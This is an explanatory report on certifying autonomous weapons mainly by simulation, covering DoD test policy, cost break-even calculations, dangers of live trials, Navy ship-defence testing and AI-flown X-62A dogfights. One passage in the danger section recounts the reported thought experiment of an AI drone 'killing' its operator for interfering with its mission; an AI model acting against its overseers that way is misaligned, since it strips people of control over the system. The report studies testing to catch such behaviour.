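# Cost, danger and rare failures as arguments for certifying autonomous weapons mainly by simulation

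## What certification asks for and how simulation enters it

Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action. Before an armed force fields one, officials must decide whether it meets its requirements, and they base that decision largely on tests. Live tests use the real weapon on a range or at sea. They are expensive, can endanger people, often lack realistic enemy equipment, and are too few to show that a serious failure is very rare. Many testers and programme offices therefore want computer simulation to supply most of the evidence. This raises the question of how much simulated results may count when live testing falls short.

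The question matters most for learned autonomy, meaning control or targeting software whose behaviour comes partly or wholly from training on data or in simulation. An engineer can read hand-written rules and work out which conditions might make them fail, but this is much harder with learned software. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how the US military tests AI-enabled and autonomous systems before fielding them, describes such models as having "high but difficult-to-anticipate dependencies" on the system around them and the conditions of use. Testers therefore try more conditions, and each added condition increases the number of runs they want.

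### The terms

In this report, certification means the official decision, based on stated evidence, that a system meets its requirements and may enter service for a stated use. Pentagon officials use the word more narrowly, for particular approvals such as safety or airworthiness, and call the larger step a fielding or production decision. Certification credit is the share of the required evidence that the deciding authority accepts from one kind of test in place of another. If a test plan calls for 100 engagements and the authority accepts simulated ones for 60 of them, the certification credit for simulation is 60% for that requirement.

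Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and its results go mainly to them. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists avoiding costly rework as one of its purposes. In operational testing, under *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), typical military users operate a production-representative system in realistic combat conditions, and the contractor's staff may take part only in the roles they would have in a real deployment. Each service has an independent agency that runs these tests. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work as intended, oversees the most important programmes and reports on them, while a separate acquisition official decides on production or fielding. DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, explains that Directive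 3000.09 also requires senior officials to review any non-exempt autonomous weapon before its development and deployment.

Testers also classify trials by whether the people and systems in them are real. In live trials real people operate real systems, in virtual trials real people operate simulated systems, and in constructive trials simulated people operate simulated systems. Many events mix the three. A team might fly a real munition over an empty range while a computer feeds its sensors a simulated column of enemy vehicles. Such a trial gives live evidence about the airframe but only simulated evidence about target recognition, so a certifying official has to check which parts relevant to each requirement were real.

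Validation means checking how closely a simulation matches the real world for a stated use, normally against live data. Verification checks only that the model matches its designers' description and specifications. A camera model can meet its specification and still give misleading results because the specification omits haze. Accreditation is the official decision that testers may use a validated simulation for a stated purpose. It does not automatically extend to other purposes. If the test agency accredits a simulation for daylight attacks on tanks, someone has to reassess it before testers use it for attacks at dusk on a road with buses.

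### What US policy already allows

American policy already allows simulation to replace some live testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) governs how testers verify, validate and accredit simulations for operational and live-fire testing. In live-fire testing, they fire real weapons at a system, or fire the system at real targets, to measure survivability and lethality. The manual applies to any model that delivers official results "in lieu of required live data", so simulation can in effect earn credit toward certification. Testers may use an accredited simulation to represent threats and targets when they have no realistic ones, to run missions they cannot create live because of "scale, safety concerns, test limitations, or other defensible constraints", and to add forces to the battlefield that cannot be spared for the test.

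Scarcity and danger therefore appear by name. Cost appears more narrowly, in Instruction 5000.98's rules on live-fire testing. These normally require a test of the complete system, loaded for combat, but the Secretary of Defense can waive it where it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical. The programme manager must then estimate the cost of both the full test and the alternative. Even with a waiver, the programme cannot rely on simulation alone, because the alternative must include physical tests, from components up to systems, alongside accredited simulation and, where appropriate, combat data.

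Manual 5000.101 requires a programme's test strategy to include simulation, partly to support the testing of "infrequent and dangerous conditions". This wording only loosely fits the argument from rare failures. An ambulance driving through an artillery barrage is an infrequent condition, and a simulator can stage it as often as testers need. But a rare failure may occur in ordinary conditions, in one engagement out of many thousands, and then testers do not know what to stage. They have to sample, which requires a simulation that is accurate in everyday conditions as well as unusual ones.

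All of these permissions carry conditions. Under Manual 5000.102, the test agency accredits a simulation only for its intended use, and only after validation under the operating conditions in which testers mean to use it. Validators may not use the data that developers used to build, fit or train the model, because agreement with those data would prove little. They must estimate the uncertainty in the results, and a lack of live data can sometimes block accreditation. For the programmes it oversees, DOT&E reviews the validation plans and independently analyses the simulated results, but it can waive the rule that accreditation must come before the official runs.

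The manual does not fix a ratio of simulated to live runs. Each accreditation plan sets its own acceptability criteria, including how much uncertainty is tolerable. The glossary of Instruction 5000.98 also leaves the balance open, because a single definition has official simulated results both standing "in lieu of" operational and live-fire data and serving "to augment live data". Major weapons programmes, at least, cannot rely on simulation alone, because the service's test agency must hold dedicated field tests under realistic combat conditions before full-rate production. Each programme judges how much of the evidence those tests must provide.

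Guidance on testing is least specific for the systems that rely most on simulation in their development. Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples, as the most mature area for test procedures. It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until procedures for them mature. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards, and developers usually train it in a simulator because it may need millions of trials. The manual therefore covers a munition that learned to recognise vehicles from labelled images, but not one that learned its attack manoeuvres by reinforcement learning, although the general instruction and the simulation manual still apply to the latter.

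The exclusion was still in force in the summer of 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of the Department of War (formerly Defense), has entries as late as 10 July 2026 and gives both manuals their original date of 9 December 2024, with no amendment. A manual added to the same series in February 2026 covers cyber testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* records an April 2026 change to the general acquisition instruction but none to Instruction 5000.98.

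*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August that DOT&E, the office behind both manuals, had removed all its public reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that transparency about the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is among the office's most important functions. This matters here because the rules leave the weight of simulated evidence to judgement, and the reports were one of the main places where the public could see how the office judged particular weapons.

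### Complement or replacement

A different Pentagon office, the one responsible for developmental testing, takes a general position in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). It advises testers to use simulation to complement their live trials, not replace them.

According to the same guidebook, simulation lets testers find design flaws early, try dangerous scenarios without risking people or costly hardware, and repeat a scenario exactly. The guidebook also lists drawbacks, including high upfront costs, a shortage of good data for the models, and assumptions that do not fully represent the real world. It warns that overreliance on simulated results may lead to unexpected performance problems in real use. One source of these problems is what engineers call the reality gap, which arises when the simulated environment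 leaves out uncertainties or interactions that the real one contains.

The guidebook is advice, and the Department of Defense states that it is not a directive. Its position is also less settled than its sentence about replacement suggests. A few pages later it describes simulation as a way to address "all operational conditions and edge cases". That is hard to reconcile with its warning about fidelity, because a simulator can present only the conditions that somebody has modelled, and only as well as they modelled them. The word "complement" also leaves open how much credit simulated runs should receive. It fits a programme with 50 live runs and 50 simulated ones, and arguably one with 50 live runs and five million simulated ones.

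### The inference

The case for certifying mainly by simulation has a simple shape:

1. Live testing cannot supply the evidence that certification requires.
2. Simulation can supply that evidence.
3. Simulated results should therefore earn the certification credit that live results would have earned.

Cost, danger, scarcity and rarity are reasons why testers cannot run enough trials, or the right trials, with the real weapon. They do not show that simulation can replace those trials. A range safety officer may forbid a live attack run near a crowd, which justifies the lack of live data on crowds but does not show that a simulated crowd moves as a real one would or looks the same to the munition's camera. The claim that simulation can supply the evidence needs its own support, chiefly from validation. Without that support, officials lack the evidence and may have to narrow the permitted use,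 look for another kind of proof, or decline to field the weapon.

A defender of simulation can fairly reply that this sets the bar too high. Live tests, with their cleared ranges and cooperative targets, are also imperfect models of war, and a rough simulation may still be better than nothing. These are good reasons to give simulated results some weight. How much depends on the requirement, since a simulation can be good enough for one and poor for another on the same weapon. Before giving simulated results the full weight of the missing live ones, an official needs to know roughly how wrong the simulation might be.

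Manual 5000.102 separates two kinds of uncertainty. Statistical uncertainty comes from chance, and testers can reduce it by collecting more samples. Systematic uncertainty comes from unknown but constant errors in a measurement or a model, and more samples do not reduce it. Simulation error, the difference between what a simulation predicts and what really happens, can be systematic, in which case more simulated runs will neither reveal nor reduce it.

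### An illustrative munition

The following example and all its figures are invented for illustration and describe no real programme. It concerns a loitering munition, a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Its targeting software is learned and must meet two requirements. Trials cost the amounts shown.

| Item | Invented figure |
|---|---|
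| Hits on valid targets | At least 80% of engagements |
| Attacks on a forbidden object, such as an ambulance | At most 1 in 10,000 engagements |
| Cost of one live run | $200,000 |
| Cost of one simulated run | $1 |

One run is one engagement under conditions drawn from the operational profile, which describes the conditions the munition will meet in use and how often each occurs. The simulated price is the cost of one more run on a simulator that has already been built and validated. This figure is also based on the assumption that the munition's software can run quickly on ordinary computers, but the Department of Defense notes in its guidebook that some autonomy software works properly only at real-time speed.

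At these prices, $20 million buys 100 live runs or 20 million simulated ones. If the munition performs exactly at its limits, the 100 live runs will contain about 20 failures to hit a valid target, which is enough to learn from, but the expected number of attacks on forbidden objects is only 0.01. Testing the forbidden-object requirement therefore takes far more runs than testing the hit requirement, and simulation looks most attractive there.

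Now suppose the munition attacks forbidden objects once in 20,000 simulated engagements, well within the limit. Twenty million runs would contain about 1,000 such attacks, and chance would typically shift that count by only about 3%. Suppose too that the simulated ambulances are cleaner and better lit than real ones, and that in the field the munition would attack a forbidden object once in 2,000 engagements. The weapon would then pass on a very precise estimate, even though its rate in the field is five times the limit. Spending another $20 million on simulated runs would reduce the margin of error, but the weapon would still pass.

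## The cost argument

*The Joint Simulation Environment (JSE)* (Minyon, 2025), a short video for the F-35 programme office, promises large-scale testing of the fighter "without the price tag of open-air testing". The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, also recommends more digital engineering in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) to make testing faster and more efficient. Whether simulation saves money depends on what live runs cost, what the simulator costs, and how many live runs it replaces.

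### What a live run costs

A live test of a munition uses up the weapon and often destroys the target. The programme also pays for the range, the instruments that track and record the flight, and the crews, who do much of their work before and after the test. *A Cost Model for Testing Unmanned and Autonomous Systems of Systems* (Deonandan, 2011) divides the work into planning, readiness review, execution and analysis. It estimates the amount of work from eight quantities, including the number of tests, the number of mission scenarios and the number of connections between systems. A team that replaces live tests with simulated ones still has to plan the scenarios and analyse the results, so it does not save the full cost of each live test.

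Missile defence offers some of the clearest public prices. In 2022 Congress's audit office, GAO, examined what the Missile Defense Agency had told Congress about its flight tests between March 2017 and September 2020. The 32 tests for which the agency gave costs came to about $1.3 billion, plus roughly $500 million for interceptors, the missiles that the defenders fire. That makes about $56 million per test, including $16 million for interceptors. The true average is probably higher, because the agency under-reported the cost of two tests by nearly $80 million. Costs vary widely between tests, and one test, FEX-01, cost only $19 million.

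The other $40 million covers costs such as targets, range services, engineers and a tracking ship, whose labour and fuel the agency budgets by the day. Engineering alone can be expensive. In one estimate, the agency budgeted $2 million for a contractor's engineering work, although its source data from two earlier tests put that work at more than $20 million.

Cheaper weapons therefore reduce the price of a test less than one might expect. In *Pentagon awards contract in race to field cheaper interceptors, missiles*, Livingstone (August 2026) reported on a Pentagon effort to develop an anti-ballistic weapon for less than $750,000 a shot. If each of the 32 tests had used one interceptor at that price, the average would have fallen from $56 million to about $41 million.

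Delays and failures raise the cost of live testing. The agency starts spending up to two years before a flight test and may order the target five or more years ahead, so a postponed or cancelled test has already cost money. GAO found nearly $160 million of such spending that the agency had left out of its reports to Congress. A failure can cost far more. According to Defense Daily, the cost of flight testing to confirm that a new interceptor worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion after flight-test failures in 2011 and the discovery of a design problem in the interceptor, which was already in production. Live testing is also slow. Defense News' *next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024) cites GAO's finding that, since 2006, the programme defending the US homeland had never completed more than two successful intercept tests in any two-year period.

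It is debatable whether testing is to blame for these costs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that programmes often cite problems found in testing as a reason for delay, but traces many of those problems to unrealistic plans made years earlier. If a live test reveals a design flaw, the cost of repair is due to the flaw rather than the test. A simulation that missed the flaw would only postpone that cost, probably until the armed forces owned more of the weapons.

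Small drones cost far less to test. In June 2026 the Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys cheap attack drones in large numbers, held qualifying trials in Michigan for its second contest. According to Alaska Native News' *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026), 49 companies took part with 79 designs, and each company brought 20 drones. At an assumed price of $5,000 each, all 980 drones would cost $4.9 million, less than a tenth of the cost of an average missile-defence test. But that is only about 12 drones per design, and a drone that destroys itself on its target provides only one test run.

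### What a simulation costs

In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense warns of high upfront costs for detailed models, the computers to run them and the staff to operate them. The guidebook gives no figure for any of these, which makes claims of savings hard to check.

Testers also need the developer's software, because a simulation of a weapon that uses machine learning is most informative when it runs the same software as the weapon. The developer may own that software and keep it closed, and the guidebook warns that programmes may have to negotiate access in their contracts. GAO's 2025 report recommends that testers receive the contractor's digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the weapon. It found that this practice was largely missing from Pentagon policy for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending. A programme that doesn't buy access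 at the start may have to pay for it later, when the developer has no competitor, or model the software without access to it.

Validating a simulation adds to its cost, because validators are not allowed to reuse the developers' data and the programme usually has to pay for new live runs. Combat also provides some useful data, but only for weapons already in service. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a review of fiscal 2025, describes the Missile Defense Agency's analysis of real engagements as highly valuable for assessing the system's performance.

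Spending continues after the simulator is finished. The guidebook advises programmes to update their models regularly as the weapon and its surroundings change, and learned software can change with every round of retraining. Upkeep can fall far behind. DOT&E's review found that more of the missile-defence models had gained independent accreditation, but Patriot, in service for decades, still lacked an accredited one. Long delays, such as those to the F-35's simulator, raise the cost further.

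Independent checks also cost money. Terrill reports that the Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff by some 74% and its budget by nearly 80% to save money. Replacing live tests with simulated ones gives the remaining staff more models to examine.

Even the price of one more simulated run is uncertain. Suppose an engagement lasts ten minutes and the weapon's software must run in real time to work properly. Ten million runs would then take about 190 years of computer time, or ten weeks on 1,000 computers. The price of $1 per run in the munition example would hold only if each computer cost no more than $6 an hour.

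### The break-even point

A simple formula brings these costs together. Let n be the number of live runs that a claim would need without simulation, and c_live the price of each. Then:

Live-only cost = n × c_live

A simulation-led programme pays a fixed cost F to build the simulator and obtain the software. It then pays for m live validation runs and N simulated runs at a price of c_sim each:

Simulation-led cost = F + m × c_live + N × c_sim

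For the invented munition, let F be $50 million, m be 100 and N be 10 million. The simulator costs $50 million, the validation runs $20 million and the simulated runs $10 million, which makes $80 million in all. The same money would buy 400 live runs. Simulation therefore saves money only on claims that would otherwise need more than 400 of them. (Whether 100 validation runs are enough is a separate matter.)

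The cost argument supports simulation for only one of the munition's two requirements. If the munition hits valid targets 80% of the time, 100 live runs will typically measure that rate to within about eight percentage points either way, and 400 will halve the margin. For a programme that can accept such a margin, simulation is an added expense. Live testing of the limit on attacks against forbidden objects, however, would take tens of thousands of runs and cost billions of dollars.

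The formula can also be turned round to show how many live runs the simulator has to replace:

n − m = (F + N × c_sim) / c_live

For the munition this is $60 million divided by $200,000, or 300 runs. The figure depends mostly on the fixed cost of building the simulator. If that cost were twice what was planned, the figure would rise to 550, while doubling the number of simulated runs would raise it only to 350.

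The example so far covers a single version of the weapon. Updates add to the cost of simulation but also strengthen the case for it, because a live-only programme may have to repeat its trials each time. If each update needs $5 million of work on the models, 20 new validation runs and another 10 million simulated runs, it costs $19 million, as much as 95 live runs. Over the original version and four updates, the simulation-led programme would cost $156 million. It would break even with a live-only programme that needed 156 runs per version, compared with 400 if there were only one version. The advantage shrinks if an update changes the weapon so much that the old models no longer fit. Several weapons programmes can also share the cost of common models, such as those of terrain or weather.

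### Cheap drones and cheaper live runs

The argument weakens as live runs become cheaper. The table keeps the munition's $60 million cost for the simulator and simulated runs, and changes only the price of a live run. The two drone prices are assumptions.

| Live run | Price | Live runs that simulation must replace |
|---|---|---|
| Average missile-defence flight test | $56 million | Just over 1 |
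| Invented loitering munition | $200,000 | 300 |
| Cheap drone, with range and crews | $20,000 | 3,000 |
| Cheap drone alone | $5,000 | 12,000 |

A missile-defence simulator would probably cost far more than $60 million, but even at $600 million it would pay for itself after replacing 11 flight tests. A programme for the cheap drone could fly thousands of live runs before simulation saved any money.

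The third row is more realistic than the fourth, because the rest of the trial can be expensive even if the drone is cheap. If the range, crews and opposing team cost $300,000 a day for 20 runs, each run costs $15,000, excluding the drone. The opposing team can be specialised. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian producer that neutralized more than 7,000 drones over 100 square kilometers*, reports that a Ukrainian company, Phantom Defense, built the counter-drone environment for the Pentagon's second contest.

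Supply also limits live trials. After that contest the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026), so using up 12,000 in trials would consume a fifth of the order. Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that parts shortages were already slowing deliveries from the first contest. A pilot normally steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone through its camera, so the programme provides little evidence of how learned targeting software would perform in live trials, although it shows how cheap the hardware for them has become.

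Testers of more expensive weapons can get some of this advantage. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends surrogate platforms, which are cheaper aircraft that carry the software under test. Its examples range from a foam hobby aircraft to a converted fighter. The loitering munition's camera and targeting software could fly on a small reusable drone. If a flight cost $5,000, the $20 million that pays for 100 live runs of the munition would pay for 4,000 flights past real vehicles in real haze. These flights would not test the final dive, and the guidebook warns that a surrogate may differ too much from the real weapon for the results to apply. But much of the doubt about a learned weapon concerns what it recognises, which a cheap aircraft can test. A comparison between expensive live runs and cheap simulated ones leaves out surrogate flights.

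### What the saving is worth

The formula compares prices and assumes that both programmes would support the claim equally well. If the simulator had a flaw like the clean, well-lit ambulances, the simulation programme would support the claim less well, however many billions it saved.

Savings on tests must also be weighed against the cost of fielding a weapon that fails. Suppose the munition programme saves $16 million by cutting its validation runs from 100 to 20, and that recalling and refitting a flawed munition would cost $500 million. The cut loses money on average if it raises the chance of fielding the flaw by more than 3.2 percentage points. This calculation leaves out anyone the weapon kills by mistake and any battle lost because it did not work.

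Even expensive tests can be a small part of a large programme's total cost. Inside Defense reports that four flight tests, planned for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, will determine whether the $17 billion Next Generation Interceptor goes into production and service. If each cost $236 million, the sum once planned for confirming the earlier interceptor, the four tests would account for less than 6% of the programme's cost. The early plan for a previous replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle, did not follow the rule of testing in flight before buying. The Pentagon cancelled that project in 2019 after spending more than $2 billion, although this does not show that earlier flight tests would have saved it.

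Supporters of simulation reasonably argue that money saved on routine runs can buy more informative live ones. Suppose the munition programme had planned 600 live runs for $120 million. The simulation-led version costs $80 million, and the remaining $40 million buys another 200 live runs, bringing the total to 300 live runs and 10 million simulated ones for the original price. Simulation can also help testers choose better live runs. The guidebook describes using it to predict which live tests would teach testers most about a system. If simulated hit rates barely change in daylight but drop sharply in haze at dusk, testers can move most of their live runs to dusk.

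This is the most persuasive form of the cost argument, and it treats simulation as a way to improve live testing. But if the simulator leaves out mud on the camera lens, its results will not lead testers to try a muddy lens. Testers therefore need to choose some live runs without using the simulator, for example by drawing conditions at random from the operational profile.

The reply also depends on the programme spending its savings on testing. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests. Two months later Sherman (2025) reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* that the agency had also withdrawn money from a simulation project, while DOT&E was warning of gaps in the simulation tools needed to assess new interceptors. Tight budgets can therefore reduce both live and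 simulated evidence. A programme that cites cost as a reason to get credit for simulated runs could commit the savings to specific live runs in its test plan before it cancels the routine ones.

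## The danger argument

Some live trials could kill people, however much money a programme has. A simulated attack hurts nobody, so testers can set one beside a crowd, in a busy harbour or against a crewed ship. How strongly this supports counting simulated results towards certification depends on whom the live trial would endanger and whether testers could move those people out of the way.

### Who is at risk

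An autonomous weapon has no crew, so a trial mainly endangers people outside it. They include the team that launches it, the pilots of any aircraft that follow it, the crew of a target ship, and people on land or water near the range.

Ordinary equipment failure can injure people taking part in live tests. In November 2013 the cruiser USS Chancellorsville was testing its defences off Point Mugu, California, when a 13-foot target drone hit its hull, started a fire and gave two sailors minor burns. A team on shore had sent the drone straight at the ship to imitate an attack. NBC San Diego's *Human Error Contributed to Drone Crash Into Navy Ship* reports that Navy investigators mainly blamed equipment malfunctions but found that human error contributed. The repairs delayed operational testing of the Navy's cruisers by about six months, according to DOT&E.

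Uncrewed craft can also hit the ships that operate them. The U.S. 3rd Fleet reports that a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, struck the side of USS Charleston just after taking off from it. Nobody was hurt, and the accident happened during a deployment, not a trial. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) describes a more recent hazard on a ship that the Navy steers by remote control during missile tests. Operators have repeatedly lost some control because of communication errors between the control console and the steering, which puts the ship and its surroundings at risk. The Navy plans to upgrade the system and has procedures for regaining control before the ship becomes dangerous.

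Learned software adds to these risks. Range safety officers normally list the ways a trial could go wrong, work out where the weapon or its debris could land in each case, and clear that area. With learned software, they cannot be confident that the list is complete. The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that AI components that testers cannot see into lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It adds that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from the user to designers, developers and testers.

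Officers can then fall back on the weapon's maximum range. Suppose the invented loitering munition flies at 100 kilometres an hour and has fuel for 30 minutes. It could reach anything within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. If officers could rely on it to stay within five kilometres of the launch point, they would have to clear only 1% of that area.

In June 2023 news outlets reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The Air Force had not run such a simulation, and the officer who told the story said he had been describing a thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that critics missed the point of testing, which is to bring out such dangerous behaviour before a weapon enters service.

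Danger is a good reason to simulate first, since a drone that attacks a simulated operator does no harm. But Wood also recalls six F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in 2007. The fault was in ordinary code, and a simulator would have revealed it only if somebody had thought to simulate that crossing.

### How safety measures change the evidence

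Safety officers have several standard ways to protect people during a live trial. Each one also takes something out of the test.

| Safety measure | What it prevents | What the trial no longer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Flight termination, a signal that stops or destroys the weapon | Flight towards people | Everything the weapon would have done after the signal |
| Geographic limits | Attacks outside a set area | How the weapon behaves without that boundary |
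| Safety pilots aboard a test aircraft | Crashes and collisions | Manoeuvres too close or too violent to risk with people aboard |
| Inert warhead | An explosion | Damage to the target and its surroundings |
| Cleared range | Injuries to bystanders | Whether the weapon spares civilians |

Some of these losses matter little. An inert warhead barely affects a test of target recognition, and testers can set off live warheads separately against empty vehicles. A cleared range matters much more, because a test in which the munition never encounters a civilian vehicle provides no evidence that it would avoid attacking one. Geographic limits can mislead if the boundary is part of the munition's software, because the munition may plan its route around a line that will be somewhere else in war or will not exist.

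Flight termination makes the hit rate uncertain because testers cannot know whether a stopped run would have hit. Suppose the munition makes 100 live runs, of which 74 end in hits and 16 in misses, while the safety officer stops the other 10. If testers leave out the stopped runs, the hit rate is 82%, and the munition appears to meet its 80% requirement. But the true figure is 74% if all 10 would have missed and 84% if all 10 would have hit, so testers cannot tell from the trial whether the munition passed.

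The problem is worse for attacks on forbidden objects, because an officer is most likely to stop a run when the munition turns towards something it should not attack. Nobody will then know whether it would have turned away a second later. Leaving out the run would remove the most important evidence in the trial. But if the run is counted as a failure, the trial has one failure in 100 runs, which is 100 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, perhaps only because the officer was cautious.

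When a run is stopped early, testers can load the munition's recorded position, speed and camera images into a simulator and let the software finish the attack there. The simulator has to predict only the last few seconds, so simulation error has less time to build up. Testers can check the method by cutting off completed runs at a similar point and comparing the simulated endings with the real ones. The stopped runs were probably unusual in some way, so good agreement on ordinary runs is weaker support for them, but this is still a modest and checkable use of simulated evidence.

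A safeguard that stays on the weapon in service, such as a run-time monitor that overrides the learned software, does not create the same gap.

### Missile raids on crewed ships

Wood points out that navies have used autonomous weapons for decades, including the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. A realistic test of such defences would send missiles straight at the ship. The US Navy does not allow this with sailors aboard, because a missile that gets through, or debris from one that is shot down, could kill them.

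The Navy tightened its rules after the Chancellorsville accident. In its review of fiscal 2014, DOT&E reported that crewed ships had to keep about 1.5 nautical miles from subsonic targets and about five from supersonic ones. The targets also had to be aimed to one side of the ship. These limits ruled out testing eight of the nine missile attacks in the requirements for one upgrade of Aegis, the combat system on the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. A missile at twice the speed of sound covers five nautical miles in about 14 seconds, and a ship's last defences have to work within that time.

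The Navy tests ship defenses on the Self-Defense Test Ship, a retired destroyer formerly called the Paul F. Foster. A crew sails it to the test area, gets off before the shooting starts and runs it by remote control, according to Breaking Defense's *Top Tester Tells Navy To Test Carrier, Destroyer Defenses With Real Missiles* (2014).

DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* describes how the Navy combines live and simulated tests for aircraft carriers, amphibious ships and some other classes. The Navy first fires target missiles at an uncrewed test ship, then at a crewed ship, and finally simulates raids using models of enemy missiles. The estimate of a ship's chance of destroying every missile in a raid comes mostly from these simulations. Live firings are too costly and dangerous to cover all the threats, so the Navy uses them to demonstrate a few cases and to collect data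 for validating the simulation.

This plan needs a test ship with the same equipment as the class under test. The Foster carried neither Aegis nor the new radar intended for the Flight III version of the Arleigh Burke destroyer. DOT&E wanted a test ship with both, but the Navy resisted. A study by a Navy programme office argued that testers could assess the destroyer's self-defence without such a ship. DOT&E found the study's reasoning flawed and contradictory, but DOT&E's full review is classified and only its summary is public. Breaking Defense also noted that it was hard to persuade the Navy to buy a new radar and combat system for a ship that would never go to war.

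DOT&E mainly argued that without a suitable test ship, there would be no realistic close-range firings against which to validate the simulation. It also objected that the Navy's existing Aegis simulation modelled the system's specification rather than the code that runs on ships. During live firings and tracking exercises in 2011, testers had found five errors in that code, four of which contributed to failed missile engagements. A simulation that assumed the code was correct would probably have missed these errors and overestimated the ship's defences.

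The Navy could answer the second objection by running the real code in the simulator, as it had done for another class of ship. It would still lack the missing live data, and experience with the test ship suggested that those data mattered. DOT&E (2015) wrote that simulations, "while useful", had failed to reproduce the results of many of its tests. In fiscal 2019, firings involving the test ship revealed severe problems in the defences of Zumwalt-class destroyers, and the Navy paused the test programme to look for the cause. DOT&E added that the Navy could not accredit the Zumwalt simulation without data from the six remaining test events.

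The Deputy Secretary of Defense repeatedly sided with DOT&E on the test ship for the Flight III destroyer. According to DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer/Air and Missile Defense Radar (AMDR)/Aegis Combat System*, the Navy was ordered in November 2016 to fund the test ship and its targets in full. It complied at first but later removed all the money, and in fiscal 2017 it had still not obeyed a second order to restore the funding. The test ship would have cost about $350 million, or 0.6% of the estimated $59 billion cost of the radar and the destroyers.

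In its fiscal 2017 review of Aegis, DOT&E called for both an accredited simulation and an equipped test ship, as it had in earlier years. A year later it asked only for the simulation and gave no reason, although it still considered the self-defence data from crewed ships insufficient.

For at least four years after accepting the first Flight III destroyer in June 2023, the Navy will have neither the equipped test ship that DOT&E wanted nor an accredited simulation of the new Aegis system. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the Navy expects to accredit the simulation in fiscal 2028. More than a year after the first destroyer was delivered, DOT&E's *DDG 51 Flight III Destroyer* reported that there were no data to judge its effectiveness, while ten more were under construction and another 13 were on contract.

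The wider disagreement continues. The Foster is almost 50 years old. GAO found that its hull was corroded, and maintenance officials told GAO that some tanks had holes in them. Navy acquisition officials said they had no requirement for a test ship after fiscal 2029. The Navy's own operational testers and DOT&E replied that these tests were still too dangerous for crewed ships and that live firings were still needed to validate simulations. In its formal response to GAO, the Navy agreed that it needs a successor to the Foster. Its most recent study of possible successors did not examine whether digital testing could fully replace the ship.

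Simulation can still greatly reduce the number of dangerous trials. GAO describes a Navy model that has cut the need for live tests by at least half, though what it simulates is not public. The Navy funded the model steadily for decades and collected extensive data for it. Its record supports giving substantial credit to a mature simulation, but is weak evidence for trusting a new simulation of a new radar based on few live firings.

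### Learned agents in a fighter

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, flew a real dogfight between a pilot and a learned program, even though such a test looks like an obvious candidate for simulation only. They used the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes how the learned programs, called agents, started by flying simulated F-16s and first controlled the real aircraft in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023, when the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16.

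The testers increased the danger gradually. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. According to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other and flew at up to 1,200 miles an hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second.

Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor its systems and switch between agents. They never had to take over, so testers never had to guess what an agent would have done if a pilot had not intervened. A safety pilot is aboard whenever the aircraft flies, according to FlightGlobal's account of a May 2024 flight that carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall against a simulated threat. This limits what the flights can show about an uncrewed fighter, which could turn harder than a human body can bear and take risks that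 no test team would accept with people aboard.

Flight also led to extensive reworking. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The total doesn't separate corrections of errors that simulation had missed from other changes, some of which were probably planned improvements. But the software clearly changed between first leaving the simulator and the end of the programme. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory called it critical to fly agents after training them in simulation, to check how the simulator differs from real flight. The same official credited the aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team revise an agent and fly it again within hours, so in this case a good safety system made live testing faster.

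### When danger forbids a trial and when it raises the price

The danger argument is strongest when testers need to study the danger to people. They can use a remotely operated ship to learn whether its defences stop a missile, but not how sailors aboard would react with the missile seconds away. Putting sailors on that ship, or putting people in front of an armed munition to find out whether it spares civilians, would be unacceptable whatever the budget.

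Much more often, danger only makes a trial more expensive. For example, a missile attack that would otherwise be forbidden can be carried out on a test ship, but at a high cost. Suppose extra safety measures raise the price of a live run of the munition from $200,000 to $500,000. The simulator and its runs, which cost $60 million, would then pay for themselves after replacing 120 live runs instead of 300. This is a real advantage for simulation, but it is part of the cost argument.

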